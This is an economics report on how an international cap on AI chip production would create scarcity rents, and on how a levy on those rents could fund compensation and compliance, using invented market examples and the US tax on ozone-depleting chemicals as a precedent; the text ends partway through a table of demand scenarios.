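# Taxing the scarcity rents of capped AI chips to pay for compensation and compliance

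## What is a scarcity rent, and why would a cap on AI chips create one?

A scarcity rent is the part of a good's price, above the cost of making it, that buyers pay only because something limits the supply. It appears whenever governments ration something people want more of, such as imported sugar or taxi licences. If states agreed to limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, each permitted chip would sell for more than it cost to produce, and someone would keep the difference. No such agreement exists. A handful of researchers have proposed or sketched one as a way to slow the development of dangerous AI systems. They have written at length about how inspectors would find and count the chips, but very little about the scarcity rent.

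### The chips and their makers

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type originally designed to draw images on screens. Google designs a rival type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A leading model needs many thousands of these chips working together in a data centre. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

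No company makes an AI chip from start to finish. A designer, usually the American firm Nvidia, draws up the circuits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90%. A foundry, a factory that manufactures other firms' designs, then prints the circuits on silicon. For the most advanced chips the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, whose share Scher and colleagues put at around 90% in 2025. They add that most AI chips come from a single family of TSMC processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to project the finest patterns onto the silicon. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast storage that sits beside the processor. The chips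 are then packaged, tested and assembled into servers.

This concentration is mostly due to cost and time. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a new chip factory takes years and many billions more. Sastry and colleagues therefore call the supply inelastic, meaning that output cannot rise quickly when demand jumps. A new entrant would also need the other specialists in the chain to sell to it. China is the main emerging exception, with a developing domestic supply chain that already makes some notable AI chips.

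A few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, host the essential steps in making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain. This report calls a state with an essential step on its territory a producing state. An excluded state has none, so a cap would affect it only through higher prices or smaller supply.

### What researchers have proposed

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest proposal for a global cap. Its plan for a "pause button" on large training runs includes a ceiling on the world's output of high-performance AI chips. Countries or blocs, such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would coordinate through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance" and allocate quotas to their own manufacturers. A chipmaker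 would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. If it exceeded its quota, it could be fined, lose its licence or be cut off from lithography tools and design software. Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

National quotas suit oil better than chips, because a barrel of oil comes from one country, while an Nvidia chip combines an American design, Taiwanese fabrication and memory that is often South Korean. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not settle which country's quota such a chip would count against, though the answer would determine which government held a quota worth tens of billions of dollars.

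Under MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of training) and monitor runs above 10^22. Chip production could continue only where inspectors were able to track it. Article VI would also let the Executive Council, whose first members would be those two countries, limit the total annual production of AI chips. The clause is meant to prevent stockpiling, because a state with a large reserve of chips could leave the treaty and build a dangerous system before anyone could react. Such a limit would leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest expansion, so it would probably be looser than a cap meant to slow AI progress.

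Neither text includes a tax on chips, an auction of quotas or any other way to collect the extra money that a cap would generate. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention taxation only as an analogy, comparing their enforcement stages to tax codes, payroll withholding and audits. They say that countries with weak regulators may need international funding to build verification systems, but not where it would come from. They also cite the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to grow less, and suggest a similar mix of incentives and sanctions for chipmakers. Congress financed the payments to farmers with a tax on the firms that processed the crops, so the precedent is more apt than their use of it suggests.

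The MIRI draft is more specific about expenses. Members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, which each member owes under an agreed scale. Governments might buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. This compensation goes only to the people and organisations that own chips. The inducement for states is that parties to the treaty may make and own AI chips, while sales to non-parties are refused by default and non-parties may face sanctions.

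Access to chips is also an incentive in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states that stay out would lose access to the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes how to track every new chip from fabrication to installation in a controlled facility, and proposes halting production at any factory where such tracking proved impossible. Such a halt would cut supply and raise prices, even if no one called it a cap.

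Sastry and colleagues come closest to discussing the economics. They consider a "compute quota", a legal limit on the computing power that chipmakers may produce each year. They warn that it would raise prices, especially hurting those who already struggle to afford computing power; reduce investment in factories; and draw opposition from powerful firms whose profits might fall. They also describe an alternative, a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at fair market value, then resell them or rent them out at a chosen pace. Such a reserve could in principle keep the scarcity rent for the public if it bought chips near cost and sold them at the higher price created by scarcity. The paper, however, treats the reserve as an expense, some of which its operator might recoup.

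### Two kinds of rent

Economists use "rent" for income beyond what it takes to bring a good to market. For a chip, that cost includes a normal profit, enough to keep investors willing to finance the factory. Rent in the chip market could have two sources, which look the same on a company's accounts.

A scarcity rent exists because of the cap, and competition would eventually eliminate it if the cap were removed and factories could expand. A market-power rent would survive the end of a cap, because it exists when a dominant seller can charge more than cost even though no law restricts output. Since Nvidia and TSMC hold such large market shares, some of what buyers pay today is very likely market-power rent. A shortage can also raise the price until new factories open.

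The distinction matters for politics as well as accounting. Producers in many industries like output limits because a limit can raise prices as a cartel would. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues doubt that chipmakers would welcome one. They reason that the market is already concentrated, so its leading firms can probably already set prices to their own advantage, and a further restriction from outside would more likely reduce their profits than raise them.

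### An illustrative market

A made-up market shows how both rents work. None of its numbers is an estimate. Let *Q* be the number of AI chips sold in a year, in millions, and let the price in thousands of dollars be

price = 60 − 4*Q*

Each additional million chips thus lowers the price that buyers will pay by $4,000. Every chip costs $10,000 to make, normal profit included, and all chips are alike. (A real cap would more sensibly count computing power, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones.)

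With many competing sellers and no cap, firms expand until the price falls to cost. That happens when 60 − 4*Q* = 10, so they sell 12.5 million chips a year at $10,000 each and nobody earns a rent. If states cap output at 5 million chips a year, the price rises to 60 − 20, or $40,000. Each chip still costs $10,000, so the scarcity rent is $30,000 per chip, or $150 billion a year.

| | No cap | Cap of 5 million |
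|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 12.5 million | 5 million |
| Price per chip | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Buyers' total spending | $125 billion | $200 billion |
| Cost of production | $125 billion | $50 billion |
| Scarcity rent | none | $150 billion |

Buyers pay more and get fewer chips, so they lose more than the rent. Without the cap, the chips are worth $312.5 billion more to buyers than they pay for them (the triangle between the demand line and the price). With the cap, that surplus shrinks to $50 billion. Of the $262.5 billion that buyers lose, $150 billion goes to whoever collects the rent. The other $112.5 billion is the surplus they would have gained from the 7.5 million chips that no one makes. Even if buyers got the entire rent back, they would still be worse off in this market. The case for the cap has to rest on a benefit outside the market, namely a lower risk of catastrophe.

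The size of the rent depends on demand as well as on the cap. A cap of 12.5 million or more would not restrict sales, so it would create no rent. A treaty like MIRI's, which bans the largest training runs, would make chips less valuable to the companies that buy them for that purpose. If the 60 in the formula fell to 40, the same cap of 5 million would give a price of $20,000 and a rent of only $50 billion. A treaty's rules on how chips are used could therefore reduce the revenue available to finance it.

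The result also changes if a single firm controls the whole supply. Without a cap, that firm would earn the most by selling 6.25 million chips at $35,000 each, for a profit above cost of about $156 billion, all of it market-power rent. A cap of 5 million would raise the price to $40,000 but cut the firm's profit to $150 billion, as Sastry and colleagues predict in their footnote. Of the $30,000 above cost on each chip, the firm would have charged $25,000 anyway, so the cap accounts for only $5,000 a chip, or $25 billion in total. The real market lies somewhere between the two cases, and Nvidia's share suggests that it is some way from the competitive one. The competitive case is easier to reason with, but its $150 billion is the largest the scarcity rent could be for that cap and demand.

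### Claims on the money

By default, the rent goes to whoever holds the right to make or sell the capped chips. If governments gave manufacturers free quotas, the manufacturers would keep the rent or have to share it with any supplier able to hold up production. If governments forced manufacturers to sell at cost, the rent would go to the buyers who got chips, since they could lease them out at the high price created by scarcity. A chip levy (any charge on capped chips, whether a tax or a quota auction) would redirect some of the money, and at least three groups could ask for it.

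A cap cannot work without the states that produce the chips, and they would give up growth in that industry. Taiwan might not be able to sign the agreement, because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A fund that paid only signatories would then exclude Taiwan, where most AI chips are made.

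Excluded states would pay the higher price and, unless someone arranged otherwise, receive none of the rent. Displaced firms and workers are the last group. In the invented market, output drops by 60%, which would hurt toolmakers, memory plants and companies that had planned data centres as well as chip designers. For a different purpose, Scher and colleagues count almost 900,000 staff at ten large hardware companies, though most of them do not work on AI chips.

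A payment to any of these groups could serve one of two aims, compensation or compliance. Compensation makes up for a loss. Compliance means getting states to join the cap and keep to it, and includes both rewards for good conduct and the cost of inspectors, records and cameras. Both aims are reasons to pay a state with a large chip factory, because it has much to lose and could also wreck the agreement. The case for paying a poor country with no chip industry rests mainly on compensation, because it has a fair complaint about the price of computing power but could do little to break a production cap.

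## Who would really pay a tax on capped chips?

The company that sends a tax payment to the government is often not the one that bears the cost. Filling stations hand over fuel taxes, for example, but drivers bear much of the cost through higher prices at the pump. Economists call the way this burden is divided the incidence of the tax. A tax on AI chips need not make computing more expensive if a cap is tight enough to restrict sales. If sellers compete, a moderate tax comes out of the scarcity rent and doesn't raise the price. If one seller dominates, buyers can end up paying some of the tax too.

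### Competing sellers

In the invented market from the previous section, buyers pay a price of 60 − 4*Q* (in thousands of dollars, with *Q* in millions of chips), each chip costs $10,000 to make, and a cap of 5 million chips gives a price of $40,000. Suppose governments tax each chip $20,000. If sellers tried to pass on even $1,000 of the tax by charging $41,000, buyers would want only 4.75 million chips, leaving 250,000 permitted chips unsold. Because each of those chips would still earn its maker $10,000 after tax at a price of $40,000, some seller would cut its price and the others would have to follow, until the price returned to $40,000. The tax would therefore reduce sellers' rent from $30,000 to $10,000 a chip and raise $100 billion for governments.

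The same reasoning holds for any tax up to $30,000. At $30,000, the government collects the whole $150 billion rent and buyers still pay $40,000. A higher tax reduces sales. With a tax of $35,000, a chip costs its seller $45,000, so nobody will sell at $40,000. Sales fall until 60 − 4*Q* = 45, which gives 3.75 million chips. The cap no longer limits sales, buyers pay $5,000 more for each chip, and revenue drops to $131 billion.

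Setting the tax $5,000 too low does less harm than setting it $5,000 too high. At $25,000 the government forgoes $25 billion, but that money goes to the sellers and no surplus is lost. At $35,000 the government forgoes $19 billion, buyers lose another $22 billion of surplus, and no one gains. The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) discusses both errors. In it, the commission's economists advised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on a similar fee for ozone-depleting chemicals. They pointed out that the EPA could set the fee correctly only if it knew the market price of every chemical and the marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) at every firm. Producers would have every reason to mislead the agency.

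Without a cap, buyers would pay the whole tax. If states imposed a $30,000 tax on this market and no cap, competing sellers would raise the price from $10,000 to $40,000 and sell 5 million chips. Price, sales and revenue would be the same as under the cap with the same tax, but here the tax would have caused the price increase. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, has this uncapped case in mind when he objects that a tax on computing power would raise costs for drug companies, weather services and everyone else who uses it. A binding cap raises those users' costs just as much, with or without the tax, so abolishing the tax would not make their chips cheaper.

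Scarcity rent is attractive to tax because taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact, as Gordon and Patel note in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, though they add that today's tax system struggles to capture windfalls. Fullerton and Metcalf (1997), in *Environmental Taxes and the Double-Dividend Hypothesis*, found that environmental rules that create scarcity rents are less efficient than rules that create none, unless the government captures the rents. Such rules raise prices, which reduces what a wage can buy, but a government that holds the rent can use it to cut other taxes.

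### One dominant seller

A single seller behaves differently because it takes its own effect on the price into account. To sell one more chip, it has to lower the price slightly on all the others, so the extra income from that sale, called marginal revenue, is less than the price. In this market total revenue is (60 − 4*Q*) × *Q*, so marginal revenue is 60 − 8*Q*.

With no cap and no tax, the firm expands until marginal revenue falls to the $10,000 cost of making a chip, which happens at 6.25 million chips. This is why a cap of 5 million lowered its profit in the previous section. At 5 million chips, the last chip sells for $40,000 but adds only $20,000 to revenue. Subtracting the $10,000 cost, it adds $10,000 to the firm's profit.

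A tax of up to $10,000 a chip does not harm buyers, because the firm still gains from selling the last chip the cap allows. At $15,000, the firm would lose money on that chip, so it sells fewer chips than the cap allows and charges more for them. For a tax of *t* thousand dollars, where *t* is above 10, it sells (50 − *t*)/8 million chips at a price of 35 + *t*/2 thousand dollars, so each further dollar of tax adds 50 cents to the price. Tax revenue is *t*(50 − *t*)/8 billion dollars, which peaks at about $78 billion when the tax is $25,000.

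| Tax per chip | Competing sellers: price | Chips sold | Revenue | One seller: price | Chips sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 5 million | $50 billion | $40,000 | 5 million | $50 billion |
| $25,000 | $40,000 | 5 million | $125 billion | $47,500 | 3.1 million | $78 billion |
| $30,000 | $40,000 | 5 million | $150 billion | $50,000 | 2.5 million | $75 billion |
| $35,000 | $45,000 | 3.75 million | $131 billion | $52,500 | 1.9 million | $66 billion |

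Raising the tax from $10,000 to $25,000 brings in another $28 billion, but it reduces the firm's profit by $61 billion and buyers' surplus by $30 billion.

Most real markets lie between the two cases. Suppose a firm holds a share *s* of the quotas and its rivals sell all the chips they are allowed. Selling one more chip lowers the price, but the firm loses money only on its own other sales. Its marginal revenue at the cap is therefore 40 − 20*s*, in thousands of dollars, and it will use its full quota as long as the tax is no more than 30 − 20*s*. A firm with a quarter of the quotas would accept a tax of up to $25,000 without cutting output, and a firm with half would accept up to $20,000. If quotas followed current market shares and one firm held 90%, roughly Nvidia's position in data-centre GPUs, the limit would be $12,000.

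A tax on profit avoids the problem. If the government takes 60% of the firm's profit, the output that earns the most before tax also earns the most after tax, so the firm still sells 5 million chips at $40,000. A 90% rate would raise $135 billion, far more than any tax per chip. A payment for the quota, due whether or not the firm uses it, has the same advantage, since holding chips back would not reduce the bill. Governments could also take away unused quotas. The Federal Trade Commission's economists recommended that the EPA keep the right to reassign the permits of producers who hoarded them.

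A heavy profit tax on a dominant firm is hard to present as a windfall tax, though, because it would mostly take market-power rent, which shareholders were counting on before anyone proposed a treaty.

### Designers, foundries and memory makers

A designer, a foundry and a memory maker each have some power over a chip's price, so any of them could end up with the rent that we have so far assigned to a single maker. Suppose the $10,000 cost is $2,000 for design, $5,000 for fabrication and $3,000 for memory (again invented figures). If the designer holds the quota and can choose among many foundries and memory suppliers, it pays them their costs and keeps the $30,000 rent. If the foundry holds the quota and there are many designers, they bid against each other for its limited output until it can charge $35,000 for work that costs it $5,000.

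When the designer holds the quota but only one foundry can make the chip, as is nearly the case with Nvidia and TSMC, neither can earn anything without the other. They have to bargain, and with equal bargaining power each gets about $15,000. Memory makers would probably do less well, because a cap that cut output from 12.5 million chips to 5 million would leave them with idle production lines and a reason to undercut one another. A tight cap would remove today's bottlenecks that exist because factories are full, but not those that exist because only one firm knows how to do the job.

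A tax anywhere in the chain reduces the rent the firms have to share. If the United States taxed the designer $20,000 a chip, only $10,000 of rent would remain. The designer would bear the whole tax until the firms renegotiated their contracts. After that, the designer and the foundry would each get $5,000 a chip, so the foundry would lose $10,000 a chip because of a foreign government's tax on another firm.

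Bargaining between the foundry and the designer can also fail. If the foundry set a price and left the designer to add its own margin, the foundry's markup would affect the designer just as a tax would. The foundry's most profitable markup would be $25,000, and even without a tax, sales would be only 3.1 million chips, which is below the cap. Any tax per chip would then raise the price further. Firms have good reason to avoid this through long-term contracts, since both could earn more by agreeing on a larger output.

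Trade quotas offer some evidence on who keeps the rent. In 1981 Japan, under pressure from Washington, agreed to limit its car exports to the United States. The Japanese government divided the limit among its own carmakers, who could then charge Americans more. The US Treasury got none of the money that an equivalent tariff would have raised. Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which governed much of the world's textile trade from 1974 to 1994, exporting governments also handed out the licences. Hong Kong let its firms trade theirs, so the licences had a market price. If those firms had kept all the rent, the cost of a Hong Kong garment, including its licence, freight and duty, should have matched the American price. Kala Krishna and other trade economists found that American prices were higher, which suggests that large importers had bargained for part of the rent. However, differences in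 quality make clothes hard to compare.

The biggest buyers of AI chips might also capture some of the rent. A cloud company that orders hundreds of thousands of chips could demand a price well below what smaller customers pay. A tax could shrink that discount, so the cloud company would pay part of the tax even though the value of a chip to the last buyer had not changed.

### Other ways the tax could reach buyers

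A fixed tax can become too high if demand falls. If a ban on the largest training runs weakened demand as much as in the previous section's example, the rent would shrink to $10,000 a chip. A tax of $15,000, modest before the ban, would then cut sales to 3.75 million and raise the price from $20,000 to $25,000. The rate would have to follow demand for AI chips, which is hard to forecast.

Chipmakers might also sell below the highest price they could get, perhaps to keep important customers loyal, and ration the chips among them. Those customers would then receive part of the rent. If a tax eliminated the sellers' margin, they would have to raise the price towards the chips' full scarcity value, and the favoured customers would lose their discount.

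Some costs do not shrink when output does. The Federal Trade Commission's economists listed three things that could reduce or eliminate a producer's windfall under a quota: higher average costs at lower volumes, factories that have no other use, and buyers who leave when the price rises. The first two matter a lot for chips, since a designer spends heavily on each new generation before selling any of it. Suppose $50 billion of the industry's yearly costs stayed the same whether it made 12.5 million chips or 5 million. That would be $4,000 a chip without the cap and $10,000 with it. A tax that took the full $30,000 would then leave firms unable to pay for the next design. Some years later, buyers would get worse new chips than they could have had, or none at all.

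The chemical company Du Pont raised a version of this objection in 1988, arguing that a charge on its ozone-depleting products would slow the search for substitutes. The Federal Trade Commission's economists replied that a firm develops a product because it expects it to be profitable, and can borrow if it lacks the cash. They thought free quotas were the greater danger to innovation, because a company that invents a good substitute lowers the value of its own permits.

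### The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

The closest precedent for taxing the rent from an agreed production cap is a US tax on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, air conditioners, solvents and foam, and on halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. Both damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit their production. Six years earlier, Palmer and Quinn (1981) of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* that the wealth a cap would transfer away from CFC users and their customers could be up to 12 times the cap's estimated cost.

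The EPA gave existing firms free rights to produce CFCs, in proportion to their 1986 output. Du Pont received 46% of the American allowances and Allied-Signal 24%. EPA officials later calculated that producers could make an extra $7.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*, and proposed charging fees or auctioning the rights. Du Pont said it expected no windfall. In *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Hembra (1989) gave a Senate subcommittee the view of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. He said that courts might regard such a charge as a tax, which only Congress could impose, and that if they struck down an auction, the country might fail to comply with the treaty. He suggested legislation instead.

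In 1989, Congress passed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals that took effect on 1 January 1990. *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?* (Fullerton, 1996) explains that legislators set the rate equal to the gap they expected between the new market price and the cost of production. They wanted the tax to capture the windfall and relied on the quotas to protect the ozone layer. The tax began at $1.37 a pound for the main CFCs and varied with the damage each chemical did, from a tenth of that rate for methyl chloroform to ten times that rate for one of the halons. (A chip levy could vary with computing power in the same way.) The revenue went into general government funds.

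The table takes its rates and revenue from two studies by Boroshok, an economist at the Internal Revenue Service: *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* and *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*. The 1990 revenue is the exception and comes from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. The production figures are EPA data that Seattle Central College reproduces. They cover only CFCs and weight each one by its effect on ozone.

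| Year | Base tax per pound | Revenue | US production of CFCs (weighted tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | none | none | 311,021 |
| 1990 | $1.37 | $360 million | 199,697 |
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580 million | 152,730 |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757 million | 127,712 |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612 million | 78,208 |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515 million | 34,728 |

At first the tax probably fell largely on buyers. The treaty's initial limit was the 1986 level, and American production in 1990 was 36% below it. A cap that far above output creates no scarcity rent, so the tax worked much like any other tax on a product. Fullerton concludes that the tax had unintentionally become the tool that reduced the use of the chemicals, and Hoerner credits it with cuts well beyond what the treaty required. The tax was not the only cause, since makers of disposable food packaging had already abandoned one of the main CFCs before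 it began, and other firms were developing substitutes.

By 1994, American law limited production to 25% of the 1986 level, or about 77,800 weighted tonnes, and producers made almost exactly that much. The price had risen much more than the tax. In *The High Cost of Cool*, a study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, Lieberman (1994) found that the wholesale price of the two most common CFCs had risen from under $1 a pound to between $8 and $10. Some retail customers paid twice that, which is consistent with the $20 or more reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*. The owner of a car air-conditioning shop told the newspaper that a refill that had recently cost $40 now cost more than $100.

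According to the trade magazine ACHR News, the tax, then $4.35, was more than twice the cost of producing CFCs, so a pound cost less than $2.20 to make. By a rough estimate, at a wholesale price of $8 to $10, the tax took between a little under half and three-quarters of the rent, meaning the gap between price and cost, and producers and wholesalers kept the rest. With production held at the limit, removing the tax would have raised their profits and done little for motorists. Boroshok likewise writes that the limits would have raised prices anyway, and that the tax captured revenue producers would otherwise have received.

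The figures for 1995 are harder to explain, because production fell to less than half of what the law allowed even though prices were still high. Du Pont had planned to stop making CFCs at the end of 1994 and continued only because the Clinton administration asked it to. Customers were also switching to substitutes or using up stockpiles. But the figures would look the same if a large producer had held back output to keep the price up, and these sources don't rule that out.

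Congress had tried to predict the rent years in advance, and such predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, Hammitt (2000) compared forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs with later market prices. Forecasts from 1986 were much too high for the two most common CFCs. Those from August 1988, when the EPA issued its quotas, appear to have been too low.

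Congress also taxed imported goods that contained the chemicals or were made with them. This brought in $80 million in 1993, about half of it from electronics that foreign factories had cleaned with a CFC solvent. A chip levy would need a similar rule for imported servers that contain chips. Congress exempted a limited amount of exports, which spared foreign buyers the tax, in part because legislators feared that countries outside the treaty would build their own CFC plants if American supplies became too expensive.

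Smugglers kept both the rent and the tax. An EPA official warned buyers to be suspicious of any refrigerant priced below the $4.35 tax, and a customs agent in Miami said that only drug smuggling was bigger there. Under a chip cap, the main temptation would be the $40,000 price, which an unlicensed maker could charge with or without a tax. But a tax would give licensed makers a new reason to cheat, because they could avoid paying it by hiding chips that were within their quota.

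### Chips already installed

A cap on new chips makes old ones more valuable. Suppose companies in the invented market already owned 10 million chips, all as good as new, when the cap took effect. The cost of replacing each chip would rise from $10,000 to $40,000. On paper, the owners would gain $300 billion, twice the yearly rent on new chips, and a tax on production would collect none of it. The true gain would be smaller, since chips age and a treaty might restrict what owners could do with them. Even so, a cloud company with a large fleet would have a lasting advantage over any newcomer that had to buy at the higher price. If governments set the tax on new chips too high and the price rose to $45,000, the 10 million existing chips would be worth another $50 billion.

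The American CFC tax did apply to some existing stocks. Each January, dealers and manufacturers who held the chemicals for sale or for further production owed a "floor stocks" tax equal to that year's increase in the rate. This stopped them from avoiding the increase by stocking up in December. The floor stocks tax raised $56 million in 1995, but it took only a small part of what the stocks had gained in value. The rate for the main CFCs rose by $1.00 a pound in 1995 and by 45 cents in 1996, while Boroshok reports stockpiles of 90 million to 150 million pounds selling at retail for $28 to $40 a pound. The tax did not cover refrigerant already inside a car or a fridge. A similar rule for AI chips would tax those held in warehouses but not those already in data centres, where the valuable stock is.

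Governments could instead charge the owners of installed chips. An unexpected one-time charge would fall on those owners, who could not undo their purchases. Buyers would expect a yearly charge, however, so they would offer less for new chips. If the charges over a chip's life were worth $10,000 when it was new, its price would fall from $40,000 to $30,000, and the rent left for a production tax to collect would fall from $30,000 to $20,000.

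## How much money could be captured?

Estimating the rent in the real market requires three figures: what buyers now pay for AI chips, how much of that is already profit, and how far the price would rise if supply fell. Company accounts give a fair idea of the first two, but the third is close to guesswork. For a cap that halved the computing power sold each year, the estimate below is about $70 billion a year in new public money. Other reasonable guesses about demand give $20 billion or $210 billion.

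### What buyers pay now

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Its data-centre division brought in $107.6 billion of this, but that includes cables and switches as well as chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that chips and the servers around them have made up 80% to 85% of the division's revenue in recent years. At that share, Nvidia is selling about $350 billion of AI chips and servers a year.

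Nvidia's rivals publish less data. Shipments are usually compared in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed on paper. By that measure, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei were far behind. Google has since grown quickly. Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You). Morgan (2026) suggests in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* that AMD may not be taking any of Nvidia's share of AI systems.

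Rivals' chips are also much cheaper for the same speed, because Google and Amazon design chips for themselves and pay suppliers a price closer to cost. According to Epoch AI, Google paid about $4,100 in late 2024 for a TPU v6e, which was nearly as fast on paper as an H100 selling for $25,000. If rivals' computing power costs between a third and a half as much as Nvidia's, it adds $60 billion to $90 billion a year. This estimate rounds the whole market to $400 billion, which is slightly cautious.

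The five designers together shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the last quarter of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the amount sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If that pace continued through 2026, the industry now sells about 11 million H100-equivalents a quarter, or 45 million a year, at an average price near $9,000 each. These figures are rough, since most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it.

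### How much of the price is already profit

Nvidia's B200, a recent flagship chip, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. That implies a gross margin (the share of the selling price left after production costs) of about 80%. Nvidia's company-wide margin was lower, at 74.8% in the latest quarter. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia sells most B200s inside larger systems, on which it probably earns less, and that the $6,400 excludes research and development.

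Gross margin overstates rent because a designer also has to pay its engineers and reward its investors. After research and other running costs, Nvidia kept 67% of its $115.8 billion in revenue as operating income, or $77.5 billion. How much of that is normal profit is a matter of judgement, but if investors needed 10% of revenue to keep financing the company, the remaining 57% would be rent. On $350 billion of AI chips, that comes to about $200 billion a year before any cap. Some of this rent comes from market power and some from the present shortage.

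The other $200 billion of the market covers everyone's costs, but it also includes the profits of Nvidia's suppliers. TSMC's gross margin in 2025 was about 60%, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, kept nearly half its revenue as operating profit. AI chips now bring in around a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, 2026). Memory makers seem to be gaining the most. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

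Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). On forecast revenue of $130 billion, that is about $4 billion less gross profit than the current margin would yield. If higher memory prices are the reason, that money is going to mostly Korean companies, and an American tax on Nvidia's profits would not reach it.

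### How strongly buyers would react

The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, the amount that buyers want is proportional to price^(−*e*). Suppose a cap reduces supply to a fraction *s* of what firms would otherwise have sold. The price then has to rise until buyers want only that fraction:

*s* = (new price ÷ old price)^(−*e*)

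new price ÷ old price = *s*^(−1/*e*)

If supply halves, the price rises 1.4 times when *e* is 2, doubles when *e* is 1 and quadruples when *e* is 0.5. This demand curve differs from the straight line in the invented market. It is easier to fit to real data, but it has no price at which the last buyer gives up, so it exaggerates the effect of very deep cuts.

There seems to be no published estimate of *e* for AI chips. For older computers, Gregory Chow's 1967 study of mainframes and Erik Brynjolfsson's 1996 study of American business purchases both estimated it at somewhat above 1. But those buyers had decades to find uses for computers as they got cheaper, whereas a cap would suddenly make chips more expensive.

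Nvidia's high margin is more recent evidence, and it suggests a low elasticity, because a company that could raise its price without losing many sales would normally do so. In the textbook model where each firm takes its rivals' output as given, a firm's margin equals its market share divided by the elasticity. Nvidia's share of 65.5% and margin of 74.8% give an elasticity of about 0.9. If Nvidia had no rivals, the same margin would imply 1.3.

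That calculation assumes Nvidia charges the most profitable price, and it probably doesn't. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. If buyers want more chips than are available at the current price, Nvidia could have charged more. It may be keeping its price down to keep customers from designing their own chips, in which case the elasticity of demand is below 0.9 over the next year or two and above 0.9 over ten years. An elasticity as low as 0.5 is hard to reconcile with a long period of normal business, because Nvidia could then have raised its profit by selling fewer chips.

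Comparing past sales growth with the fall in price would overstate the elasticity of demand. People mainly bought more chips because AI became more useful, and they would have bought more even at a constant price. Computing power per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, so the price of computing power has fallen by about 24% a year, while the amount sold has grown 2.5-fold a year. Crediting all of that growth to the falling price would give an elasticity of 3.3.

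One reason to think demand is fairly elastic is that chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown. If the price of computing doubled, these companies' total costs would rise by more than half unless they bought less. Few could pass all of that increase on to their customers.

### Three scenarios for one cap

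Suppose states capped output at half the late-2026 rate, or about 22 million H100-equivalents a year. The table assumes that costs fall in proportion to output and that demand does not otherwise change.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of demand | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Price compared with no cap | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
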